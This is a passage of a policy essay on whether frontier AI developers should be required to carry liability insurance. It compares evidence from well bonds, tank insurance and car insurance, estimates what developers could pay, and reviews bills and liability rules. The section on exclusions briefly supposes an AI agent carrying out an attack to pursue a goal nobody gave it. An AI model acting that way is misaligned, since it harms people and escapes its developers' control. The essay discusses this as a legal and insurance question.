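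Differences in the contracts could explain why drivers became less careful and well operators did not. An operator must repay the surety for any claim paid under a bond, whereas a driver does not have to repay a car insurer. Tank owners do not repay their insurers either, but an insurer can charge less for a better tank before any leak occurs. A car insurer usually learns how somebody drives only from past accidents and tickets, which is close to Shavell's case of an insurer that cannot observe care.

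The finding on no-fault laws also supports a basic assumption behind these requirements, that liability makes people more careful. Drivers already have a reason to be careful because they risk their own lives, but if reducing their liability led to more deaths, then liability must have been making some of them more careful still.

### Whether the money arrives

None of these studies measured how much victims received, but the value of the damage prevented in Texas can be roughly calculated. Boomhower estimates that the average orphan well there does about $120,000 of damage, including the state's cost of plugging it. With 13 fewer orphan wells a month, the requirement would have prevented almost $19 million of damage a year. Most of the $120,000 comes from the risk to groundwater, and Boomhower warns that the estimate rests on many strong assumptions.

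The bonds themselves cover little of the cost of plugging a well. The Sierra Club testified to Texas legislators that plugging a well costs $23,000 on average, more than ten times the bond that Texas requires for a well 1,000 feet deep. By contrast, the $1 million of coverage required for a fuel tank is eight times the average cost of cleaning up a leak.

Low bonds may also allow hazardous operations to move back to financially weaker firms. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American wells often change hands, and that low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value firms. The wells then produce about as much as before but are less likely to be plugged. Some of these sales may happen because small firms can run old wells more cheaply, but that alone would not easily explain why the new owners plug fewer of them.

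The reverse happened in 2002, when wells moved from small Texas operators to larger ones. The two findings are compatible, since a new requirement can push out the weakest firms once without changing the incentive to sell a well shortly before it must be plugged. A bond close to the full cost of plugging would reduce that incentive, because the seller could no longer get a better price from a buyer who planned to abandon the well.

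In 2025 the Texas legislature passed a more direct rule, a bill requiring operators to plug wells that have been inactive for at least 15 years (The Texas Tribune, 2025). The number of orphan wells in the state has continued to grow, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. This growth shows that requiring a bond has not been enough to get old wells plugged, though it doesn't refute Boomhower's finding, which concerns the change around 2002.

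State tank funds had trouble paying too. By the end of August 1995, Michigan's fund had approved $67 million in payments but could pay only about $1.5 million a month, so paying the full amount would take almost four years. Leaks that nobody cleans up keep spreading. A fund that charges everyone the same can therefore fail to pay for cleanups as well as fail to prevent leaks.

### From thousands of small firms to a few large ones

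Boomhower studied more than 8,000 well operators, most of them very small. The largest fifth hardly reacted to the requirement, probably because they could already pay to plug their wells. Their response therefore doesn't show that such requirements have no effect on large companies. A company worth billions whose worst accident could cost tens of billions is more like the small operators, because it couldn't pay for all the damage.

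The benefit of pushing out weak firms is less likely to carry over to frontier AI. Texas had thousands of operators, and the ones that took over the small firms' production had better environmental records. If one of five frontier AI developers could not get insurance, a rival might hire its staff and buy its computers without being any more careful. Officials might also hesitate to enforce a rule that would close one of a few important companies, whereas closing a driller that earns $27,000 a year attracts little attention.

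Whether the firms that remain take extra care depends on whether the insurer knows which precautions work. Yin and colleagues cite an Environmental Protection Agency estimate that about 6,300 new tank leaks occur in the United States each year. With that many accidents, insurers could learn that steel tanks rust. An insurer of a few firms whose disasters are very rare has almost no accidents to learn from, but it has fewer firms to watch and can study each one closely.

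*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that whether insurance reduces harm depends on the type of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on how the insurance market is organized. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks insurance could do most to reduce catastrophic accidents that injure strangers, because customers do little to make firms prevent them. But Trout does not expect this in frontier AI unless the government designs the requirement carefully. The studies of wells, tanks and cars can't test this argument, because none covers an industry with a few large firms and very rare disasters.

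A similar study could not settle the matter quickly either. If five firms each had a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a disaster, one would happen about every 20 years on average. If a requirement halved the risk, one would happen about every 40 years. It could take many decades to detect the difference by counting disasters, so researchers would have to look at smaller incidents or at the precautions the firms take.

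## Whether frontier AI developers could pay

If a developer could pay for all the harm it might plausibly cause, inability to pay is no reason to make it buy insurance. To find out whether it could pay, a legislator has to estimate the damages that courts might order it to pay and compare them with an estimate of how much victims could collect from it.

If criminals used an AI model to do $100 billion of damage, a court might hold the developer liable for all of it, part of it or none. Nobody knows which accident to expect either, so it is better to test whether a developer could pay for losses of several sizes than to search for one correct figure. Victims could collect the developer's insurance plus the cash and saleable property it still has when the court rules, less whatever other creditors take.

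### Trout's $20 billion test

In 2025 Trout used figures from July of that year to examine whether each of the main developers could bear a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that sum because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. It is not an estimate of how much an AI accident might cost. He works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he reports that it did not pay for the research.

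The table gives his figures and conclusions. The startups' revenues, apart from OpenAI's, are annualized, which means one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Developer | Revenue | Valuation | Could it bear $20 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon | Hundreds of billions each | Trillions each | Yes |
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion in 2024 | $300 billion | Unclear |
| xAI | $100 million | $80 billion | More likely than the other startups |
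| Anthropic | $2 billion | $60 billion | Possibly, by raising more money |
| Scale AI | $0.9 billion | $13 billion | Probably not |
| Cohere | $100 million | Not given | Probably not |
| Mistral | $30 million | $6 billion | Probably not |
| Imbue | Under $10 million | $1 billion | Probably not |

Trout puts the net assets of each of the four big companies in the hundreds of billions of dollars, although the sources he cites give total assets, before subtracting debts. He thinks their revenues or market values alone would show that they could pay, and that seems right for a $20 billion loss.

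The small startups mostly own algorithms, brands and know-how, which would fetch little in a bankruptcy. Their staff could leave for a rival, since California doesn't enforce noncompete clauses. Trout concludes that a $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt them and leave victims with only part of what they were owed.

He found Anthropic and OpenAI harder to judge. Anthropic might be able to raise the money if its investors didn't pull out. OpenAI was unlikely to have $20 billion available. By one report it had lost $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied that it could lose as much as $14 billion in 2026. Investors had kept funding it despite these losses. After a disaster they might do so again, or they might rush to sell, and then OpenAI could soon be bankrupt.

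Trout considers xAI financially safer because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backs it, and because it controls a very large supercomputer. But with limited liability, Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company. Trout valued the supercomputer's chips at about $4 billion but could not tell whether xAI owned them.

### Newer figures for Anthropic and OpenAI

Much better figures are now available for Anthropic, which filed a prospectus with detailed accounts on 26 October 2026, as a company must before selling shares to the American public. It had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June 2026, plus $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Six months earlier the total was $20.28 billion, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. A $20 billion liability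 would have used up nearly all of Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in December 2025, but less than a sixth of them by the end of June.

In November Anthropic (2026) announced the sale of 956 million new shares at $83 each, or $79.4 billion before fees. It also planned to sell $26 billion of shares to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If Anthropic's operations have roughly paid for themselves since June, it should now have more than $200 billion.

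OpenAI has not yet gone public, so outsiders know less about its finances. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to the website Your AI Reference (2026). By October it was telling investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Its losses have also grown, and it is unclear how much of the $122 billion is left. Still, a $20 billion liability would probably no longer bankrupt it.

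Most of the developers Trout considered doubtful in 2025 would therefore pass his test today. Their wealth rose in little more than a year and could fall just as quickly, so any law that exempts developers from insurance because they are rich would need to check their wealth often.

### What a catastrophe would leave

News reports about AI companies usually give revenue or valuation, but neither measures how much a company could pay victims. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 but made an operating loss of $693 million, because it spent more than its revenue on computing, staff and other costs. A developer could also lose its revenue after a disaster. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers, and many of its large clients had no long-term contract.

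A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. On Anthropic's first day of trading, its shares reached $115 and closed at $97.17, a fall of more than 15 per cent, although nothing had gone wrong. At the close the company was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue. It could use this value to pay victims only by selling new shares. At $1.3 trillion, it could probably sell enough to pay a $200 billion judgment. But if a disaster had cut the value of the business below $200 billion, new investors would in effect be giving their money to the victims, and few would buy.

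Net assets are what a company owns minus what it owes, according to its accounts, and they can be misleading. Anthropic, for example, recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that came from notes and other financing that can turn into shares. These became more valuable as the company did, and accountants counted the increase as a loss although no money had left the company. Accounts can also make a company look better off than it is, since a contract to buy computing in future years generally doesn't count as a debt until the supplier provides the computing.

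Liquidation value, what a company's property would sell for if it closed, is the closest measure of what victims would get. For an AI company this may be little more than its cash. Regulators might forbid the sale of a model that had just helped cause a disaster, and the staff would leave. Its computers may also belong to someone else. An investor newsletter, Augment Pulse, describes a reported deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic's creditors could not seize those chips.

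Other creditors would also have claims on the cash. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a higher total of about $637 billion for the named contracts, and thezvi's own total is roughly $800 billion. If Anthropic failed, its suppliers could claim damages for the broken contracts, less what they could earn by renting the computers to others. If, for example, $200 billion was left to split between victims with a $200 billion judgment and suppliers with $200 billion in unsecured claims, the victims would get half of what they were owed.

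The money might also be gone before the court ruled. Anthropic's commitments of $450 billion over seven to ten years come to $45 billion to $64 billion a year. If its revenue stopped and it kept paying its suppliers, $200 billion would last three to four and a half years, less than the five and a half years the Maldonado-Andino family waited for their verdict.

### Losses beyond any developer's means

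Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, worries about losses far larger than $20 billion. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), he argues that the largest harms AI might cause greatly exceed what AI companies would fetch in liquidation, and that the part of a judgment above that value has no deterrent effect. He points out that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) uses the same figure and adds the $125 billion of damage from Hurricane Katrina as a benchmark for an attack on infrastructure.

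Damages for a pandemic could be lower than its total cost, because courts often refuse to compensate businesses whose only loss is trade. But compensation for deaths alone could ruin any developer. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an accident that kills a million people. At $3 million a death, the value the FAA has used for rocket launches, the damages would be $3 trillion.

The next table compares four sizes of loss with what different developers could probably pay. It assumes that a court holds the developer liable for the whole loss, and the entries are rough judgments. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is a partial precedent for the smallest loss. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the settlement.

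| Developer | $1 billion | $20 billion | $200 billion | $16 trillion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, by borrowing or selling shares | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Only if it keeps nearly all its cash for victims, or investors rescue it | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably | Only if investors rescue it | No |
| Small developer, including one that releases open weights | Doubtful | No | No | No |
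| Thinly funded subsidiary | Only if its parent pays | Only if its parent pays | Only if its parent pays, and perhaps not then | No |

A developer that releases open weights publishes the model itself, so anyone can download, run and alter it. People can keep using the copies after the developer has gone out of business, much as an abandoned well can keep leaking. Weil thinks a court might plausibly hold the developer liable even for harm done with an altered copy. But a small developer could not pay much. At the annualized revenue Trout reports for Mistral in 2025, the company would take 33 years to bring in $1 billion.

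The rich companies could also do their AI work through a subsidiary that owns little. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026, but that money would not automatically be available to people an AI subsidiary had harmed. A regulator therefore has to apply any solvency test to the company that would be liable, or get a binding guarantee from its parent.

Trout and Weil disagree less than they seem to. Trout tested whether developers could pay losses up to the limit of what he thinks insurers can cover, so he could not have found a shortfall for larger losses, which are Weil's main concern. Together, their arguments make it harder to justify requiring insurance on the ground that developers lack assets. A $20 billion policy would greatly help people harmed by a small developer or a subsidiary without assets, but it would do little about the largest losses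 that a rich developer could cause.

Take a developer from which victims could collect $200 billion, and a possible loss of $16 trillion. In Shavell's model, the developer counts only 1.25 cents of each dollar of harm, so it would turn down precautions that prevent almost $80 of harm for each dollar spent. With a $20 billion policy on top of its own assets, victims could collect $220 billion, and the figure would rise only to about 1.4 cents. Anthropic itself states in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports. (Companies going public commonly list a great many risks, so this is not a forecast.)

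Weil accepts that insurance can't pay for such losses, and would leave them to other remedies. But he argues that many precautions that would reduce ordinary claims, such as better protection against theft of the model or closer monitoring of AI agents, would also make a catastrophe less likely. If he is right, a policy with a limit of $20 billion could reduce the risk of much larger losses, but only if the insurer asks for those precautions.

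### Competition, reputation and overconfidence

Trout first presented limited assets as the main reason AI developers would take too little care. In 2025, to his own surprise, he came to think other pressures distort spending on safety at least as much, and some of them would affect even a developer that could pay any judgment.

Competition is the most important factor. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so a developer gains an advantage by fixing that. They are much less likely to notice research that slightly reduces the chance of a rare catastrophe. Many leaders of the industry also believe that whoever first builds an AI with general human-level abilities will gain an enormous advantage, so any delay looks risky to them. A startup that depends on investors may fear falling behind this year more than a disaster that will probably never happen.

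As evidence, Trout points to reports of developers rushing tests for dangerous capabilities, or running them only after release. He also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers in which 70 per cent thought that safety research should get more priority. Fewer answered "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, and he takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are more neglected. But the survey can't show that competition is the reason there is too little safety research.

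Anthropic's prospectus gives some support to this view. In it, the company warns investors that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers everywhere to slow the release of new capabilities. But thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

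Rivals can also copy much of what a developer learns about safety. The developer pays for the research but gets only part of the benefit, so it does less research than would be worthwhile for the industry as a whole.

Reputation has a similar effect, because an accident at one company may turn the public against all of them. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. A careless AI developer would likewise suffer only part of the harm from a public backlash. Even well-intentioned developers may be too ready to act if each decides alone. If each of five developers has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, the chance that at least one releases it is almost 10 per cent.

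Overconfidence is another of Trout's reasons. Founders of young companies tend to be optimists, and people find it hard to take seriously a kind of disaster they have never seen. This is a fairly direct argument for making insurance compulsory. An insurer can set a premium without sharing the founder's optimism, but an overconfident founder will think the premium too high and won't buy the policy unless required to.

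Trout doesn't measure the size of these effects. To show that they matter more than limited assets, he asks readers whether Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, and he expects the answer to be no. But Shavell's model also predicts no change in a company that already meets an asset minimum. The $80 billion version is a better test, since OpenAI probably had much less than that in 2025. Still, it rests on a guess about two people, and it doesn't show how they would act if they expected to pay for a loss of trillions.

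If Trout is right about competition, the case for a mandate does not depend on developers being unable to pay for the harm they cause. Every developer would have to satisfy an insurer, so none would fall behind its rivals by taking the precautions its insurer demanded. The same is true of any rule that binds all developers, including a direct order to run certain safety tests. Competition is therefore a reason to choose insurance over direct regulation only if insurers know better than officials which precautions to require. Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that they do, since American reactor operators already had liability insurance at the time of the Three Mile Island accident but set up a body to inspect one another's plants only afterward.

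The reason for the mandate also affects when the policy should start paying. If the concern is a lack of assets, cover should start only after the developer has paid out everything it owns, as Weil would prefer, so that the developer still has all its assets at risk. But a policy that paid only after the developer had spent $200 billion would pay so rarely that the insurer would have little reason to send inspectors. To counter competition and overconfidence, the insurer needs to have money at stake in smaller, more likely accidents. It would under a policy that pays from near the first dollar, but such a policy brings back the moral hazard that Weil's version avoids.

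## Defining who must insure, and against what

A liability policy pays only what the insured legally owes, so requiring AI developers to buy one helps victims only if some other rule makes developers liable. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft report about frontier AI policy, Weil and Arnold (2025) object that the draft treated insurance as if it could work without liability. They argue that premiums will stop reflecting the risk if gaps in the law, new immunities or weak enforcement let developers avoid liability.

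In the earlier example, a fully insured firm buys the $50 million safety measure because it lowers the fair premium by $60 million. If victims would win only one case in four, the measure would lower the premium by only $15 million, and the firm would not buy it. That is hardly more than the $12 million the measure saves the firm without insurance. Victims would have to win more than five cases in six for insurance to change the firm's decision.

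The tanker treaty lays down strict liability and the duty to insure together. No legislature seems to have done the same for frontier AI.

### What a victim would have to prove today

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to write malicious software that closes a city's hospitals and shops for a week. The criminal has no money, so the victims sue the model's developer for negligence. They must first show that the developer owed them a duty of care. American courts seldom hold one person liable for another's crime, though they sometimes do if the defendant created the danger. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that few precedents settle who pays for damage caused by rogue agents, or how careful a developer has to be.

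Product liability law might spare the victims from proving carelessness, but the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, notes that courts are unsure whether a model is a product. The victims would also have to identify a defect, which is difficult when the malicious software came from the same ability that customers pay for.

Claimants must then prove causation. The developer can argue that the criminal would have done the same harm with a rival's model or a search engine. The best evidence is in the developer's records. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that secrecy at AI companies makes liability hard to establish. If the criminal downloaded an open-weight model and ran it at home, there may be no records.

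A user's crime can also break the legal link between a developer's carelessness and the harm, unless the crime was foreseeable. A developer's own safety tests may count against it, since a company that has measured how much its model helps hackers would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable. A negligence rule could therefore discourage some testing. The test results would matter much less to the verdict under strict liability.

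Finally, the law doesn't compensate every loss. If a patient died because the hospital closed, the family has an ordinary claim. But most American courts refuse to compensate strangers for purely financial losses, so a shop that lost a week's sales without any damage to its property usually has no claim. An attack on payment systems could therefore cost the economy billions while producing few valid claims.

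If the victims had a 70 per cent chance of winning on each of four independent issues (duty, carelessness, causation and the user's crime), they would win 24 per cent of the time, roughly the one case in four assumed above. The 70 per cent is invented to illustrate how several moderate doubts can combine into a large one.

### A liability rule borrowed from nuclear power

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special rule for "Critical AI Occurrences," events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the kind of weapon involved, or the people and things affected. The developer would be strictly and solely liable for these events, up to a fixed cap, and would have to carry insurance.

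Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, and the developer would lose most defenses based on the victim's conduct. It could still show that a victim wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit the damage. Trout favors strict liability, relying on research finding that developers can usually prevent harm at the lowest cost, especially when models act autonomously and customers know little about them. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI also favors it, at least for harm that comes from building systems with unpredictable capabilities. Strict liability would also make an insurer's job slightly easier, because the insurer would not have to predict how a jury would judge the developer's safety practices. But victims would still have to prove that the model caused their loss, and a statute would have to state whether they could recover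 purely financial losses.

Trout argues that liability already stops at what a developer can pay, so a cap well above that level, backed by insurance, would leave victims better off than they are now. He expects premiums to be prohibitive without a cap. He also thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would lead developers to do less rather than take more care.

The case for the cap has weakened since 2024. Anthropic and the largest technology companies may now be able to pay about as much as the cap, so it might protect them rather than their victims. Liability above the cap might also lead developers to take more care. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 trillion loss by 0.1 percentage points, which saves society an expected $1 billion a year. Under unlimited liability, a developer able to pay $600 billion would take the precaution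 because it would cut its expected liability by $600 million a year. Under a $200 billion cap, it would not, because the reduction would be only $200 million.

The argument about premiums is also weaker than it looks, because an insurer covers damages only up to the policy limit, even if the developer owes more. A law can therefore limit how much insurance a developer must buy without limiting its liability.

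Making the developer exclusively liable helps insurers. Suppose an insurer is willing to lose $1 billion on any one event, and an accident could lead to claims against the developer, a cloud provider, an app maker and a hospital. If all four want cover, the insurer can safely offer each only $250 million. If only the developer can be liable, it can offer the developer the full $1 billion. Exclusive liability also prevents years of litigation over how to divide the blame.

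One objection is that deployers, the businesses that use a model, would have less reason to be careful. A hospital could let an agent dispense drugs without a pharmacist's approval and owe its patients nothing for any resulting deaths that counted as a Critical AI Occurrence. Trout cites findings that deployers can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous. But deployers still decide what an agent can access, and limiting that access may be the most important precaution.

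A developer that had to pay for its customers' mistakes would try to control how they used its model. It could forbid dangerous uses, charge more for them or cut customers off. This works only if the developer can see how customers use the model, which it can't once it has published the weights. If only the developer could be held liable, even a terrorist who used the model would be protected from being sued, so any statute would need an exception for deliberate harm.

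American nuclear law suggests a compromise. Suppliers can still be liable, but the operator's insurance covers them too. A law for AI could let victims collect from the developer's policy regardless of who was at fault, then let the insurer recover money from a careless deployer. Deployers would still have a reason to be careful, and victims would not have to wait while companies argued. But deployers would want insurance against the insurer's claims, so insurers would lose some of the extra capacity they gain when one party is exclusively liable.

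### A model bill that leaves out insurance

In July 2026 the institute published a model law for American states, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier AI developers strictly liable, without a cap, for harm that includes at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
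- more than $1 billion of property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

Deaths and injuries count if they come from one event or from a single developer's models over 12 months, and property damage also adds up over 12 months. An accident that killed 99 people and did $900 million of damage would probably fall outside the rule, leaving victims to rely on ordinary law. Early victims might not know for months whether the rule covered them.

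The bill and Trout's proposal treat deployers differently. The bill exempts them from its own strict liability but leaves them liable under any other law, so the hospital in the example could still face a negligence claim. Frontier developers who contributed to the same model would be jointly liable, so a victim could collect the full damages from the richest of them, which would partly make up for another developer's lack of assets.

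But the bill doesn't require developers to hold insurance or otherwise prove they could pay. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes harm too large for any insurer to cover. That may be true of the worst disasters, but the bill's property threshold is only $1 billion, a twentieth of what Trout later estimated commercial insurers could cover for one company.

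One clause might make insurance harder to buy. The bill cancels any contract term that requires someone other than a frontier developer to "indemnify, defend, or hold harmless" a developer for liability under the Act. The clause is meant to stop developers from passing their liability to customers, but a liability insurance policy also contains this kind of term. A court would probably recognize the clause's purpose, but an insurer might not want to risk relying on that. A state that adopts the bill should add an exception for licensed insurers.

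### What the law requires so far

No American or European Union law appears to require frontier AI developers to insure against the harm their models could do to others. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Democrats won both houses in November, but it was unclear on 1 December what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills the current Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027.

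Most recent laws and bills on frontier AI deal with safety plans and disclosure. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large developers to publish a safety framework, pay for audits and report serious incidents. It would not require developers to carry insurance or give victims a claim against them. It would also make licensed private auditors almost immune from suits over catastrophes. In September one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, was still urging a House committee to take it up (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

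The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside assessment and incident reporting. Insurance isn't on that list. But the bill might stop a state from also making developers open their models to an insurer's inspectors, because that could count as outside assessment.

Anthropic's draft bill would require testing, safety plans and outside evaluators, and would let a judge block a dangerous model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) does not list insurance among the bill's duties. Illinois has gone further than Congress with SB 315, which the governor signed in July. According to Dougherty's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026), the law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and report incidents. Like earlier laws in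 California and New York, it is about transparency, not insurance.

Other proposals would make it easier to sue. On 7 October 2026 Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act to help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). A week earlier Senators Hawley and Murphy had proposed making developers liable for hacking by their agents if the developers failed to take reasonable precautions despite knowing, or having reason to know, that the agents could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). A draft by Senator Blackburn would cover financial harm as well as injury and property damage, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). All three would expand the liability that insurance could cover, but helping victims sue does not ensure that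 developers can pay.

The White House prefers existing liability law to new rules. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, consider liability law more effective. In October the administration's new AI task force told companies to disclose incidents and remedy "any and all harm", which a company can't do without enough money. Relying on liability instead of regulation therefore strengthens the case for requiring companies to prove they can pay.

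Another Illinois proposal, SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would reduce liability. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), it would protect a developer from claims over critical harms if the developer had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms would include 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The bill would largely remove liability at almost the same level of harm at which the Future of Life Institute would make it strict. Requiring insurance could do little alongside such a law, because a developer that had published its reports would owe nothing for catastrophes caused by negligence. Insurers normally exclude deliberate harm, so a policy would cover only recklessness. Weil and Arnold oppose such protection because a developer that has met the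 listed conditions has less reason to take further precautions.

Sources disagree about whether California's SB 813 became law. Weil wrote in July 2026 that it had failed, but according to a press report that September, it had been signed into law. Both could be true if legislators revived the bill in August, the last month of their session. As introduced in 2025, it concerned certification by licensed private auditors and did not require developers to carry insurance.

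In October 2020, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law making operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable and requiring them to carry liability insurance. The duty would have covered businesses that ran a system and those that provided continuing technical support for it. But liability for deaths and injuries from one operation of a system would have been capped at €2 million in total, so if 100 people had died, their families would have received an average of at most €20,000 per death.

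The Commission instead proposed a weaker measure, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault and causation easier to prove, and left insurance for a later review. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from December 2026, cover software, including AI, but they don't require insurance and entitle only individuals to compensation. The EU's AI Act requires the private bodies that check some high-risk systems to carry liability insurance, but not the developers of those systems.

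| Law or proposal | Status | Effect on developers' liability | Duty to insure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | No new claim for victims | None |
| CLAIM Act | Draft, October 2026 | Easier for third parties to sue | None reported |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Announced October 2026 | Liability for hacking by agents | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Mainly disclosure duties | None |
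| Illinois SB 3444 | Proposed | Protection from many catastrophic claims | None reported |
| Future of Life Institute model bill | Offered to states, July 2026 | Strict above its thresholds | None |
| European Parliament's 2020 text | Never became law | Strict, with a low cap | Yes, for operators |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | Easier proof of fault and causation | None |

### Choosing the developers

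Many of the transparency laws exempt small companies. Illinois covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. These thresholds make sense if the aim is to spare small companies paperwork, but an insurance law that borrowed them could exempt the developers least able to pay. By Trout's figures for 2025, neither Mistral nor xAI would have met the Illinois threshold.

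Computing power is a better starting point, because it has no direct connection with wealth. The FRONTIER Act and the model bill both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A training run of that size costs tens of millions of dollars, so the smallest firms would be exempt anyway. But the FRONTIER Act adds the computing used for the original model to what a later developer uses to modify it, so without a revenue threshold, a student who slightly altered a published model might face the same insurance requirement as OpenAI. A law could avoid this by counting only the computing that each developer uses itself.

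A computing threshold will also miss some dangerous models as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. The regulator therefore needs the power to lower the threshold, but the FRONTIER Act would only let officials raise it.

The model bill adds a test of danger, covering only models capable of causing catastrophic harm. A court can apply this test when deciding liability because the harm has already happened. The test doesn't suit an insurance duty, because developers would have to apply it to themselves before any harm occurred, and an optimistic developer would conclude that its model was harmless and that it needed no policy.

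### Published models and foreign developers

The Future of Life Institute would hold the developer of an open-weight model strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or altered versions of it for five years after release. Victims would have six years from discovering their injury to sue. A claim could therefore arrive more than a decade after release, when the developer may have stopped paying for an annual policy or gone out of business.

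The law could require the developer to pay at release for a policy covering the full five years, or to set money aside, much as operators of wells post a bond. Either would be expensive for a small developer and might stop it from publishing. Shavell's analysis suggests that stopping publication is desirable if the model does more harm than good. But most of the benefit of a free model goes to people who pay the developer nothing. The developer may therefore be unable to afford the premium even for a model worth having, like Shavell's driver, who values driving highly but earns no income from it. The required sum for published models may have to be lower, or someone else may have to help pay.

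Foreign developers raise the same problem that tanker owners once did, because their assets may be out of victims' reach. The model bill would apply whenever the harm affected a resident of the state or the developer's model was available there. This would give victims a claim but might not help them collect. Insurance from a company with assets in the country would help them collect, particularly if they could sue the insurer directly.

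Governments can keep an uninsured tanker out of port. The closest equivalent for AI is to forbid cloud companies and app stores from offering a model whose developer has no certificate of insurance. That could work for a commercial service but not for a file that people can download from abroad. If foreign developers can avoid the requirement, domestic ones will complain, with some justice, that they have to pay for insurance when their competitors don't.

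### Exclusions to forbid

A law that requires "liability insurance" without defining it could leave developers with policies that don't cover AI disasters. Ordinary business policies typically cover bodily injury and damage to tangible property, so they may not pay for destroyed data or a network outage. The law should list the harms that the policy must cover and forbid exclusions for those harms.

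The most important exclusions to forbid are those for harm caused by AI, cyberattacks, criminal use of a model by others, and altered copies of a published model. The law should also forbid exclusions for a company's own products, like the one that left opioid claims against Endo uncovered. An exclusion for war could matter if a foreign government stole a model and used it for an attack. Insurers may refuse to cover that risk at any reasonable price. In that case, the legislature has to decide who will bear it, as Congress did for risks that insurers of space launches won't cover.

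Insurers should be able to exclude harm that the developer's managers intended. But an AI agent may carry out an attack to pursue a goal nobody gave it, and an insurer could argue that the damage was intentional. The model bill prevents developers from using an AI model's autonomy as a defence. An insurance law needs a similar rule that only people's intentions count when deciding whether harm was intentional.

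### When the duty should begin

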